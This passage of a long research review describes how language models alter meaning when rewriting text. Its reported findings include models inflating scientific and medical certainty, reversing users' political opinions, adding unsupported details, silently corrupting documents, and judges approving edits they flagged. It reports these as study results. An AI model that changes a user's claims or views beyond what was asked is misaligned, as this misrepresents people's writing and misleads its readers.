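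1. Delete the phrases typical of the source's style. A program counts how often each phrase of up to four words occurs in, say, positive and negative reviews, adds one to each count and divides. If "delicious" appeared 300 times in positive reviews and nine times in negative ones, its ratio would be 301/10, or 30.1, above the threshold of 15 used for one set of reviews. "Chicken", with counts of 400 and 380, would stay.
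2. Retrieve a sentence in the target style whose remaining words are similar. For "The chicken was", that is more likely to supply "bland" than "rude".
3. Generate the new sentence from the remaining words and the retrieved phrases.

The simplest version pastes the retrieved phrases into the gaps, so it keeps every word it hasn't deleted. On the same reviews, human raters gave it 3.9 out of 5 for content but only 3.0 for grammar. A version in which a neural network writes the final sentence scored 3.7 for content and 3.3 for grammar. The network can make the phrases fit together better, but it can also change words that should have stayed. For example, it turned "great food but horrible staff and very very rude workers" into praise for the staff and a "very efficient atmosphere", with no mention of the workers.

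To check their assumption against human behaviour, Li and colleagues also asked crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of reviews while preserving the content. The workers kept only 61% of the words that the program had classed as content in one set of reviews and 71% in another, not counting common function words. In a sample of the first set, 70% of the changed content words were unimportant, such as "whole" in "whole experience", and 18% were paraphrases. People who are trying to preserve content evidently make some unnecessary changes too.

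Krishna and colleagues took the opposite approach and paraphrased everything:

1. They trained a paraphraser on pairs of sentences that mean roughly the same thing but share few words and little word order.
2. They used it to turn text in the target style, such as Shakespeare's plays, into plainer English, and trained a second model to turn the plain versions back into the originals.
3. To transfer a new sentence, the system paraphrases it and passes the result to the second model.

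The first paraphrase is meant to remove the original style. On text in eleven styles, it changed about half of the words and lowered a classifier's accuracy at recognizing the original style from 89% to 43%.

The paraphrase method clearly makes more unrequested changes to wording. A later delete-and-generate system that Krishna and colleagues tried copied its input almost word for word. But keeping words didn't keep more of the meaning, judging by their comparison on a formality benchmark:

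| System | Style | Word overlap with references | Similarity of meaning | Fluency | Joint score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy the source | 8.0 | 32.6 | 80.9 | 90.1 | 6.4 |
| Delete and paste in phrases | 37.1 | 36.4 | 67.8 | 32.3 | 7.8 |
| Delete, retrieve and rewrite | 52.8 | 21.9 | 47.6 | 16.3 | 4.2 |
| Paraphrase everything | 57.7 | 31.1 | 69.7 | 93.8 | 38.7 |

The joint score measures content by similarity of meaning. The paraphraser's large lead comes mostly from fluency, and its lead in meaning over simple pasting is under two points. Even that small lead is uncertain, because the model that measured similarity also helped select the paraphraser's training data. The task is also unfavourable to deletion, since formality affects spelling, punctuation and sentence structure as well as individual phrases.

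Human raters compared the paraphrase method only with the two neural systems from 2019 and 2020, neither of which deletes style words. They accepted 76% of its formality rewrites as paraphrases of the source, and under 25% of the other systems' rewrites. On the eleven styles, its errors included changing "little straws of carbon" to "straw". In a rewrite meant to sound like Shakespeare, it also changed the location of classes from Ray Hubbard to "the house of the Dukedom".

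### What current language models add and lose

A chatbot asked for a new style rewrites the whole sentence, so it resembles the paraphraser more than the deletion systems. It makes fewer crude mistakes than the models of 2020, but there is still a trade-off between changing style and preserving content. *HyperStyler* (2026) reports human ratings of several systems that imitated particular authors. Llama 3.1 scored 0.59 for style and 1.07 for content, GPT-5.4 scored 0.47 and 1.17, and ParaGuide, a dedicated system, scored 0.44 and 1.20. The systems that scored lower for style scored higher for content, although the differences in content were small.

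Certainty is one kind of content that models often change. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, gave five models single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. They asked for a paraphrase, a *New York Times* version of the scientific findings, or a simpler version of the radiology findings for a patient. GPT-5.4 mini then judged whether the source or the output expressed its main finding with more certainty. These are the shares of outputs in which certainty changed:

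| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

The Claude and Gemini models tested were smaller versions. Most of the five models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. In one case, a radiologist had listed a lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding, and Qwen3's paraphrase presented it as the cause. Models raised certainty more often when they paraphrased medical text repeatedly. Claude did so in 20% of cases after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

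Every model made more changes when asked for news style. Claude and Gemini tended to adopt the conventions of science journalism, with phrases like "Scientists have" and stronger verbs such as "discovered". The user asked for that style, but presumably not for a stronger finding. For four of the five models, simplifying for patients changed certainty less often than plain paraphrasing did, so a larger change of style doesn't always change the content more.

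These percentages include slight shifts, which people often disagree about. In a check with 129 annotators, agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But GPT-5.4 mini agreed with the annotators' average judgement better than a typical annotator did. Human writers also inflate findings. Belem and colleagues cite earlier estimates that around 30% of scientific findings are stated more strongly as they pass through the media.

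When models simplify text, they often add information. *Translate or Simplify First* (2026), a study of simplification between French and English, found that additions were the most common kind of error. In one example, a model simplified a passage about "CTG", a test given on admission to a maternity ward. It expanded the abbreviation to "Cardiotocography", called it a "screening test" and added that it takes place when the mother arrives in the delivery room. The human version has none of this. Expanding the abbreviation seems a reasonable part of simplifying, but the delivery room is a new detail. Unsupported additions are now common enough that there is a 2026 competition, described in *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (2026), in which systems find the affected sentences in machine-written simplifications and classify the errors.

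### Model judges miss small changes of meaning

Developers increasingly use language models to check whether a rewrite kept the original meaning. In *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged that 94.8% of Claude's paraphrases of Twitter profiles preserved the content, but each judge gave only a yes-or-no answer for each paraphrase.

Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, tested how well such judges notice a small change in a claim. Each of 80 passages received one planted edit, such as "roughly 1.5 percent water" becoming "exactly 1.5 percent". Four models judged the passage with only that edit, and then a version in which another model had reworded everything around the edited sentence. They judged the second version again with a checklist that told them to look for changes in certainty, frequency, scope and similar features.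 All the versions should have failed, but the judges approved many of them:

| Judge | Edit alone | Edit inside a rewrite | Same rewrite, with checklist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 (27B) | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

The judges sometimes mentioned the change and accepted it anyway. DeepSeek approved a rewrite while mentioning a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift", then rejected the same text when it had the checklist. This suggests that judges consider the overall message when asked a plain question about meaning, so the 94.8% figure for Claude's paraphrases may be too high.

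The checklist makes judges stricter, so they may also reject good paraphrases, but the experiment didn't measure this. The judges accepted nearly all the harmless control texts, but those differed from the source only in their heading. The rewriting model had instructions to keep every other claim and qualification, yet a review of 24 rewrites found possible further changes in meaning in 20.

### Whether style and content are separable

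All these measures assume that content can be held fixed while style changes. *Text Style Transfer* (2020), a review of the field, calls it an open question whether systems can separate the two. Krishna and colleagues define style as the word choice and sentence structure that can vary while the meaning stays roughly the same, so they exclude changes of sentiment. They acknowledge that others disagree, including the linguist Penelope Eckert, who considers style and meaning inseparable. Li and colleagues do include sentiment transfer, but concede that for some tasks the division between content and style doesn't follow phrase boundaries.

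*Contextualizing Variation in Text Style Transfer Datasets* (2021) treats style and content as entangled to different degrees and in different ways. Making a negative review positive changes its meaning but keeps most of the details, while rewriting a medical text for lay readers can lose details without changing the meaning. Other style changes, such as turning "do not" into "don't", leave practically all the content alone. *Does It Capture STEL?* (2021) includes tests of contractions and of spellings such as "numb3r", though it also finds style and content hard to separate in general.

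Entanglement also affects style scores. In *Style or Content?*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognize the style of different Bible translations. When the translations in the training data shared few passages, the classifiers relied partly on what the passages were about, and did worse once those clues were gone. More shared passages made them more robust, so researchers can reduce the problem by using training data with the same content in every style. Most text collections lack this overlap, so a system can raise its style score by changing the content. For instance, adding a dukedom to a sentence would probably make it look more like Shakespeare to both a classifier and a reader.

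Hedges are among the hardest cases. Belem and colleagues regard "X may cause Y" and "X causes Y" as having the same underlying meaning, and treat certainty as a separate property that a rewrite should also preserve. Kaliutau treats the hedge as part of the claim, because "may cause" allows for situations that "causes" rules out. Both agree that a paraphrase should keep the hedge, but their disagreement matters more when a user asks for a more confident tone. That request plausibly permits deleting "I think" before an opinion, but changing "may cause" to "causes" gives the user a claim that their evidence might not support.

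## Changes of meaning and voice when models revise people's writing

Research on style transfer mostly tests single sentences. People more often give a model a longer text of their own, such as an essay or a post about politics, and ask it to improve the writing. That request allows new wording almost anywhere, but most writers would still expect the result to make the same argument and sound roughly like them.

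### Student essays revised by their authors and by models

Abdulhai and colleagues used the 86 essays in *ArgRewrite V.2*, which university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student drafted an opinion piece about self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised the draft. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, using their five kinds of request, so they could compare each model's revision with the student's own.

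The researchers measured changes in meaning with embeddings, which they plotted along the top two principal components, the directions in which the embeddings varied most. Each draft became a point, and an arrow from the first draft to the revision showed how far the essay had moved and in which direction. The students' own revisions gave short arrows pointing in many directions. The models' general revisions gave longer arrows that nearly all pointed the same way, into an area of the plot where no student's essay lay.

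For vocabulary, they used Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares how often each word occurs in two texts. If P and Q are a word's frequencies in the two texts and M is the average of P and Q, then

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

where the sums run over all the words. The result is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the texts share no words. Changing "she likes school" to "she enjoys school" gives 1/3, because one word in three is new. Word order makes no difference, so "the perks outweigh the cons" and "the cons outweigh the perks" have a divergence of 0.

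Most of the students' revisions diverged from their first drafts by about 0.2 to 0.3. Claude Haiku changed the essays' meaning least of the three models, but its general revisions averaged 0.476. GPT-5 mini's figure was nearly three times the students', and many of its revisions exceeded 0.7.

The models also made the essays less personal. In general revisions, they used 57% to 90% more adjectives and 40% to 60% fewer pronouns, while the students usually changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. Positive words became 37% to 54% more common and negative words 24% to 38% more common.

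The revisions also changed some conclusions. One student gave arguments for and against self-driving cars, said that both sides had valid points and concluded in favour of the cars. GPT-5 mini's general revision left out most of the objections and ended with the claim that the cars' potential "makes continued investment and deployment the responsible course", although the student hadn't mentioned investment.

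### How much of the change the requests allowed

Abdulhai and colleagues also report large changes under a prompt they call "minimal", which reads "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." Adjectives increased by 40% to 87%, and pronouns fell by 31% to 56%. The average vocabulary divergence was between 0.57 and 0.62, higher than Claude Haiku's for general revision. A model could follow this prompt by replacing every sentence with another of the same length, so these figures show what models do when told to rewrite an essay, but not how they edit for a user who wants few changes.

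The grammar request has a different problem. The models received the expert's comments with it, and those comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording. A model that has to correct the grammar but also has advice on strengthening the argument has some reason to change the argument. The researchers repeated the revisions without the comments, which helps to separate the two effects. This table shows how far the essays moved on average:

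| Request | Embedding model | Revised by | Shift with comments | Shift without comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammar | Gemini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.033 | 0.012 |
| Grammar | Gemini | GPT-5 mini | 0.042 | 0.013 |
| "Minimal" | MiniLM | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.312 | 0.347 |
| "Minimal" | MiniLM | GPT-5 mini | 0.294 | 0.240 |

The two embedding models use different scales, so the grammar rows can't be compared directly with the "minimal" rows. Without the comments, the shift from grammar correction fell by about two-thirds. The shift from "minimal" revision rose for one model and fell for the other, so the instruction to rewrite probably caused most of that shift. Measured with MiniLM, grammar correction without comments shifted the essays by only 0.039 for Gemini and 0.051 for GPT-5 mini, a small fraction of the "minimal" shifts. A plain request for grammar correction therefore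 changed the essays much less than the study's main results suggest.

One essay can change seriously even when the average shift is small. When asked to correct grammar, Claude Haiku reversed a student's comparison of perks and cons and added that America is not ready "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages". A comment from the expert might have prompted the new condition, but probably not the reversal. The researchers say models frequently changed conclusions, but they give examples and no count, so it isn't clear how often this happens.

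The comments don't explain all the changes, since emotional language shifted even more without them in general revision. The common direction of the arrows is harder to interpret because every essay was about self-driving cars. The models moved the essays towards supporting the technology, which could reflect a general optimism about technology or something specific to this topic. All three models were small and now have successors. The students' revisions are also an imperfect standard for what a request for general improvement allows, because people revising their own work may change little to save effort.

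### Whether the content survives

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict this in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They studied more than 880,000 texts and concluded that language models keep the core content of what people write but make their styles more alike.

In one experiment, they took 1,000 computer science papers and 1,000 Reddit stories from before ChatGPT's release and had three models, all now old, polish them. They gave each text a score for the complexity of its writing and calculated the variance of the scores. A lower variance means that the texts have become more alike in complexity, whether or not they have become simpler on average. The researchers put the significant reductions at 21% to 50%. Their published variances for two of the prompts give a slightly wider range:

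| Model | Papers, grammar | Papers, rephrased | Stories, grammar | Stories, rephrased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini Pro | −18% | −21% | −24% | −16% |
| GPT-3.5 | −21% | −22% | −25% | −31% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | +23% | −29% | −24% | −51% |

Correcting grammar with Gemini or GPT-3.5 reduced the variation in the papers nearly as much as rephrasing did, or more. Correcting grammar with Llama 3 increased the variation, although the increase wasn't significant in the main test.

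Most of the 880,000 texts come from a separate analysis of Reddit stories, research papers and local news published between 2018 and 2024. Variance fell in all three after ChatGPT's release, but this is weaker evidence that language models were responsible. The research papers were already becoming more alike before the release. The amount of AI-written text didn't significantly predict the fall in the news articles. It did in the stories, but with a 20-month delay, which is hard to estimate reliably from 83 months of data.

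The conclusion about content rests on cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. For 87% of the rewrites, the similarity to the original was above 0.95. If embeddings have a length of 1, the distance between them is

distance = √(2 − 2 × similarity)

so a similarity of 0.95 corresponds to a distance of about 0.32. That is close to the shifts from "minimal" revision that Abdulhai and colleagues describe as large. The comparison is rough, because the studies used different embedding models and one measured distance in only two dimensions. But it shows that a similar amount of movement can look like faithful editing or like distortion, depending on the standard. Sourati and colleagues compared the rewrites with a perfect match, while Abdulhai and colleagues compared them with the authors' own, smaller revisions.

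The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Models probably keep a text's subject and most of its points but change the wording, the emphasis and occasionally a claim. Neither embedding measure can show how often claims change, because reversing one comparison in a long essay would barely affect the score. Sourati and colleagues give no scores for pairs of different texts on the same subject, so it's hard to judge how strict a threshold of 0.95 is.

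They provide better evidence about voice. They trained classifiers to infer authors' traits from unedited texts, then applied them to the models' rewrites:

| Trait | F1 on originals | F1 on rewrites | F1 from guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age group | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Moral values | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Empathy | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Political affiliation | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
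| Personality | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Gender | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The classifiers weren't much better than guessing to begin with, so even small drops removed about 36% of that advantage for gender and 85% for age group. Their mistakes also leaned toward judging the writers of rewritten texts to be older, male, Democrats and less empathetic. A classifier trained on rewritten texts might find other clues, so some of the information may have survived in a different form.

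### Political posts that change sides

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, tested whether models shift political messages in a consistent direction. They had nine models revise Twitter posts or turn one-sentence arguments into posts, covering 13 contested topics. In the system instructions, they told the models to keep "the user's voice and meaning". For the Twitter posts, they asked the models to improve the post, make it more engaging or write a more polished version. LinkedIn offered a similar feature for more than two years before dropping it in 2026.

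Five classifiers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the researchers averaged the scores, giving more weight to the more accurate classifiers. The main analysis covered posts that stayed on the same side. All nine models shifted the scores in consistent directions on many topics. Google's Gemma 3 (12B) moved Twitter posts significantly towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it moved them towards "against".

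The effect is easier to see in the posts that changed sides. This table compares Gemma 3 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the study:

| Topic | Against → for, Gemma 3 | Against → for, GPT-5.6 Luna | For → against, Gemma 3 | For → against, GPT-5.6 Luna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feminism | 61% | 19% | under 1% | 1% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 57% | 15% | 6% | 1% |
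| Gun control (from an argument) | 32% | 21% | under 1% | 1% |
| Donald Trump | 8% | 4% | 8% | 3% |
| Atheism | 1% | 4% | 19% | 2% |
| Death penalty (from an argument) | under 1% | 2% | 22% | 11% |

GPT-5.6 Luna reversed the position of a post much less often, but it still rewrote nearly a fifth of the posts opposing feminism to support it. Both models reversed some opinions far more often than the opposite opinions.

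Some of these reversals are obvious. One Twitter user mocked the United Nations for worrying about ice cracking in summer and added the hashtag "#climatechangehoax". A small model from the French company Mistral rewrote the post as a report of new research on thinning Arctic ice, with the hashtag "#ClimateAction". It may have failed to detect the sarcasm, which is common on Twitter and easy to lose when a model polishes the wording.

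Other changes in score are less convincing. One person wrote about being asked repeatedly whether they were going to become a vicar. The classifiers scored this post as against atheism, and as more strongly against it after the larger Gemma 3 model (27B) reworded it, although neither version contains an opinion on atheism. The classifiers were right about 87% of the time on the Twitter posts and 82% on those about feminism, so the table will include some false reversals. As a check, the researchers told Gemma 3 to adopt various political viewpoints, and the shifts changed as expected, which suggests the scores do measure something about opinion. No human readers judged the edits.

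A request to make a post "more engaging" allows stronger language, so stating the same opinion more firmly is only partly over-editing. None of the requests allowed the model to reverse the writer's opinion.

To estimate the effect on a whole population, the researchers used a model of opinion in which people keep some attachment to their original view and otherwise move towards the views they read. Suppose everyone gives weight λ to their original view, and an AI editor keeps a share m of each expressed opinion and pulls the rest towards a fixed point. In a network where influence is evenly balanced, the eventual shift in average opinion equals the editor's one-off effect multiplied by

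(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

With λ = 0.3 and m = 0.9, the multiplier is about 1.9. In simulations on real social networks where 60% of users relied on the editor, the shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off effect. These results assume that users post whatever the editor returns and that readers respond as the model predicts, so they show how a small bias could spread but aren't a forecast.

The strength of an opinion can also change when its direction doesn't. *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test of drafting. GPT-5.4 wrote arguments for a given position, and a separate call to the same model then tried to identify the position. It correctly identified "agree strongly" and "disagree strongly" at least 98% of the time, but plain "agree" and "disagree" only about 14%, mostly because it classified moderate arguments as strong ones. Some of these errors may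 come from the identification step rather than the drafting.

### Traces of a first language

A writer's first language often shows in their English, which makes it a convenient way to measure loss of voice. Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces*, took 450 learners' essays, 50 from each of nine language backgrounds, and edited them to different degrees. They then masked names and places and asked GPT-4o to identify the writer's first language. The middle column shows how much each version differs from a human's minimal correction, as an edit distance relative to its length:

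| Version | Difference from human minimal correction | First language identified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 13.0% | 88.9% |
| Minimal correction by a human | 0% | 85.1% |
| Minimal correction by a dedicated system | 9.7% | 84.2% |
| Free correction by GPT-4o mini | 26.3% | 64.9% |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o mini | 54.2% | 28.7% |

Correcting all the grammatical errors by hand lowered the identification rate by about 4 percentage points. When GPT-4o mini corrected the grammar without limits on how much it could change, the rate fell by 24 points. The difference of about 20 points comes from how GPT-4o mini's corrections differ from the minimal ones, and it roughly measures how much voice over-editing removes. A second model, Qwen3.6-Plus, identified fewer of the originals but showed the same downward trend.

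One essay by a Hindi speaker lost more of its original wording with each heavier edit. The writer says every English learner "searches the way how to learn english". The minimal correction is "searches for the way to learn English", which is grammatical but still has an unusual structure. Free correction changes it to "searches for ways to learn English". In the paraphrase, learners seek "ways to improve their skills", which is more idiomatic but less specific. The writer also begins several statements with "As we know", a habit that may come from South Asian classrooms. Both corrections kept the phrase, but the paraphrase mostly removed it, and GPT-4o then misidentified the writer's first language as Chinese.

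Each essay in the experiment was edited only once. Real users might put some of their own phrases back, or lose more of them over repeated edits. The experiment also covered only English and used GPT-4o mini, an old model.

### Who bears the cost

Second-language writers stand to lose the most of their own voice to this kind of editing, but many will welcome the change. A job applicant, for example, may want to keep an employer from guessing their first language, to avoid prejudice. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had readers judge political paragraphs by British adults without knowing whether AI had helped. AI assistance roughly quadrupled the odds that readers took a writer for a native English speaker. Changes of meaning are a greater risk, because a writer who is less sure of their English may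 not notice them.

None of these studies tested dialects separately, but correcting dialect can also change meaning. In African American English, "She be at school early" means that she is usually there early. A model that corrects it to "She is at school early" changes a statement about her habit into one about the present. If the writer wants standard English, as in a formal letter, the right correction is "She is usually at school early".

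People whose writing differs most from a model's usual style are likely to see the largest changes. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, AI raised perceived confidence by 18.3 points out of 100 for writers who had seemed unsure and by 2.6 points for those who had already seemed confident, so writers appeared more alike. Some of the hesitant writers will have gained a clearer argument, but others may have written hesitantly because they weren't sure of their views.

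One reply is that many users like the result. Writers in that study wrote their own paragraph, then could edit an AI version until it reflected their opinion. They edited the AI version in only 23% of cases and preferred it to their own paragraph in 63%. About half of those who preferred it said it expressed their opinion better. In a separate trial by Abdulhai and colleagues, people who relied heavily on a chatbot to write an essay more often ended up with a neutral position and felt the essay was less in their own voice. They were still about as satisfied as people who wrote without a chatbot.

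Someone who sees both versions and chooses the model's has accepted the new wording, even if they didn't ask for it. This is a good argument for harmless rewording, but it is weaker for changes of opinion. Röttger and colleagues asked writers how acceptable various effects of AI assistance would be, and the writers rated making their views seem more extreme at only 35 out of 100. AI assistance made their views seem more extreme by an average of 4.5 points. That average includes paragraphs the models wrote from notes or from a single rating of agreement. When a model only improved or rewrote a finished paragraph, its effects on readers' impressions were roughly half as large.

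Warning writers about these effects changed neither how often they edited the AI text nor how often they preferred it. They may have accepted the effects in exchange for clearer writing, or not noticed them in their own paragraph. Writers had little at stake in the study and might read more carefully before sending a letter to an employer. Their satisfaction also doesn't show how the edits affect readers, who see only the edited version and can't tell that the writer's own view was more moderate.

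## Omission and corruption in long documents

Over-editing is harder to notice in a long document, and the model has more chances to do it. Someone who asks a model to fix a paragraph can easily compare the result with the original, but few people would do that for a 20-page report. If a model miscopied one token in a thousand, as in the earlier example, it would copy a 1,000-token passage without an error about 37% of the time, but a 4,000-token report less than 2% of the time.

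Most of the measured damage to long documents comes from occasional large failures, which the person who delegated the work may lack the time or expertise to find.

### Missing text is hard to notice

A wrong word is at least on the page for a reader to question, while a missing sentence leaves nothing to see. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, tested whether language models can find omissions when they have both versions of a document. They removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, of the numbers from sequences and of the changed lines from software updates. For example, if the original sequence began 117, 121, 125 and the shortened one began 117, 125, the model had to answer 121. The documents averaged 2,700 tokens. These are some of the F1 scores:

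| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Software updates | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87% | 95% | 31% | 71% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 73% | 96% | 40% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54% | 58% | 36% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 48% | 39% | 42% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 25% | 38% | 29% | 31% |

Added text was much easier to find than missing text. When the researchers inserted lines from *Harry Potter* into the poems, all three models they tried scored about 99.5%. One of them, GPT-4.1 mini, had scored only 30% on missing lines.

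Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in the transformer, the type of network behind these models. A transformer gives different weights to the tokens in a text, and a gap has no token to weight. When they marked each gap with a placeholder, scores rose by 35.7% on average. This fits their explanation, although the placeholders also showed the models where to look. Reasoning before answering helped much less, raising the scores of Gemini and Claude by 7.9% on average while adding about 8,000 tokens, roughly three times the length of the document.

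The models did worse when fewer lines were missing, especially in poems and number sequences. That is discouraging for anyone who wants a model to check an edit, because a careless edit is more likely to lose one clause than a tenth of the text. But these models are now old, and newer ones may do better. An ordinary file-comparison program would find every missing line in this test. It is less useful after a full rewrite, because it flags every reworded sentence along with the missing ones.

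### The round-trip test

*AbsenceBench* measures whether models notice missing text, but not how often they drop text themselves. Losses can build up when a model edits the same file repeatedly, because each edit starts from the last version, including its errors. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), a study of AI agents that pass messages to one another, cites earlier findings that repeated generation distorts information in chains of translations and that accuracy in some multi-stage systems collapsed within five stages.

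Testing this on ordinary documents takes a lot of work, because someone has to write out the correct result of every edit. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) avoids that work by having the model make an edit and then undo it. If the model does both perfectly, the result matches the original, so the original serves as the answer key.

One of their documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organization. The first instruction tells the model to split the ledger into a separate file for each category of expense. The second tells it to merge the files back into one ledger in date order. This simplified version has three invented entries:

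| Stage | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| Original ledger | 3 March, travel, $40; 5 March, food, $25; 9 March, travel, $60 |
| After splitting | Travel file: 3 March, $46; 9 March, $60. Food file: 5 March, $25 |
| After merging | 3 March, travel, $46; 5 March, food, $25; 9 March, travel, $60 |

In this example the model miscopied $40 as $46 when it split the ledger, then merged the files correctly. Comparing the first and last rows reveals the error, even though nobody specified what the split files should contain. The model receives each instruction in a new session, so it doesn't have the original ledger when it merges the files.

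To make the comparison, the researchers wrote a separate program for each type of document. The program for recipes extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Changing "200 g" of butter to "0.2 kg" does not affect the score, but changing it to "800 g" lowers it substantially. General-purpose measures were a poor substitute. When the returned document was about as long as the original, GPT-5.4's similarity ratings had a correlation of only 0.47 with these programs' scores.

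The full benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 sets of documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, fiction and music notation. The documents to be edited are real ones of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens. Each set has five to ten reversible edits and another 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that the model doesn't need. In the main experiment, each model made ten round trips, or 20 interactions, with each set. The score after k interactions is

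score(k) = similarity(original, document after k/2 round trips)

and it is given below out of 100.

### Losses over 20 interactions

All 19 models lost content, and their average loss by the end was about 50%. These are the three best models and four others:

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
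| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 74.4 | 66.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

A short test can be misleading. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip, but finished nearly 16 points apart.

Losses slowed over time. If Gemini had kept losing 3.2% of what remained on every round trip, it would have finished at about 72 instead of 80.9. One reason for the slowdown is that most sets had fewer than ten edits, so some edits were repeated. In a separate experiment on a smaller group of documents, GPT-5.4 finished at 87.1 when it repeated a single edit ten times and at 66.9 when it cycled through different ones. A user who keeps asking for new kinds of change may therefore lose more than the main results suggest. Losses still continued over longer runs, and GPT-5.4 was down to 58.7 after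 100 interactions.

The type of document also made a large difference. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it still scores at least 98 after 20 interactions. Seventeen of the 19 models met this standard for Python code, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, met it in only 11 of the 52 fields. In single round trips, GPT-5.2 averaged 97.3 on scientific and engineering documents and 89.9 on everyday ones such as calendars. It did better on repetitive documents and worse on ordinary prose, though both effects were small.

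To measure the effect of length, the researchers shortened documents from five fields to several sizes and gave GPT-5.4 the same edits at each size. At about 1,000 tokens, its score fell from 97.3 after one round trip (two interactions) to 91.4 after ten. At about 10,000 tokens, it fell from 90.1 to 59.9. On average, each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 points after ten. The results for individual sizes were uneven, as we would expect with only five documents at each size. For example, the 6,000-token versions scored higher than the 1,000-token ones after one round trip but much lower after ten.

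The unneeded files also lowered scores. Without them, GPT-5.4 scored only 0.4 points higher after two interactions but 6.3 points higher after 20. The three older GPT models tested this way finished 3 to 8 points higher. Giving a model a whole folder when it needs one file may make damage to that file more likely.

### Sudden failures and the kinds of damage

Most of the damage to individual documents happened in a few round trips, although the average score declined smoothly. Laban and colleagues call a drop of at least 10 points in a single round trip a critical failure. These failures accounted for between 81% and 97% of the total loss, depending on the model.

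Better models had fewer critical failures and had them later. By the end, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs included at least one, compared with 55% for GPT-5.4 and 96% for GPT-4o. Gemini's drops outside these failures added up to only about 3 points per run. Finding the first few edits perfect therefore gives a user limited assurance about the next one.

The researchers also estimated how much of the loss was deletion (content that disappeared) and how much was corruption (content that was still there but wrong). For documents made of countable elements, such as ledger entries or recipe steps, they used these formulas, with the score on a scale from 0 to 1:

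coverage = min(elements returned / elements in the original, 1)

deletion = 1 − coverage

corruption = coverage − score

If a model returns 95 of a ledger's 100 entries and scores 0.80, deletion accounts for 0.05 of the lost 0.20 and corruption for the other 0.15. Deletion's share of the loss is therefore 25%. That share was 22% to 27% for the two Claude models tested and 70% to 73% for the weak models GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano.

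This method can count deletion as corruption. If a model drops five entries and invents five others, the number of entries stays the same and the whole loss counts as corruption. When the researchers labelled individual failures instead, deletion's share ranged only from 28% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 43% for GPT-4o and one version of GPT-5. Both methods indicate that stronger models mostly corrupt content rather than delete it, but the second shows a smaller difference between stronger and weaker models.

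Corruption is probably the harder problem for users because it is harder to notice. A ledger with one wrong amount looks the same as before, whereas a document that has lost a third of its entries is visibly shorter, and counting the entries would reveal the loss.

### Why basic tools didn't help

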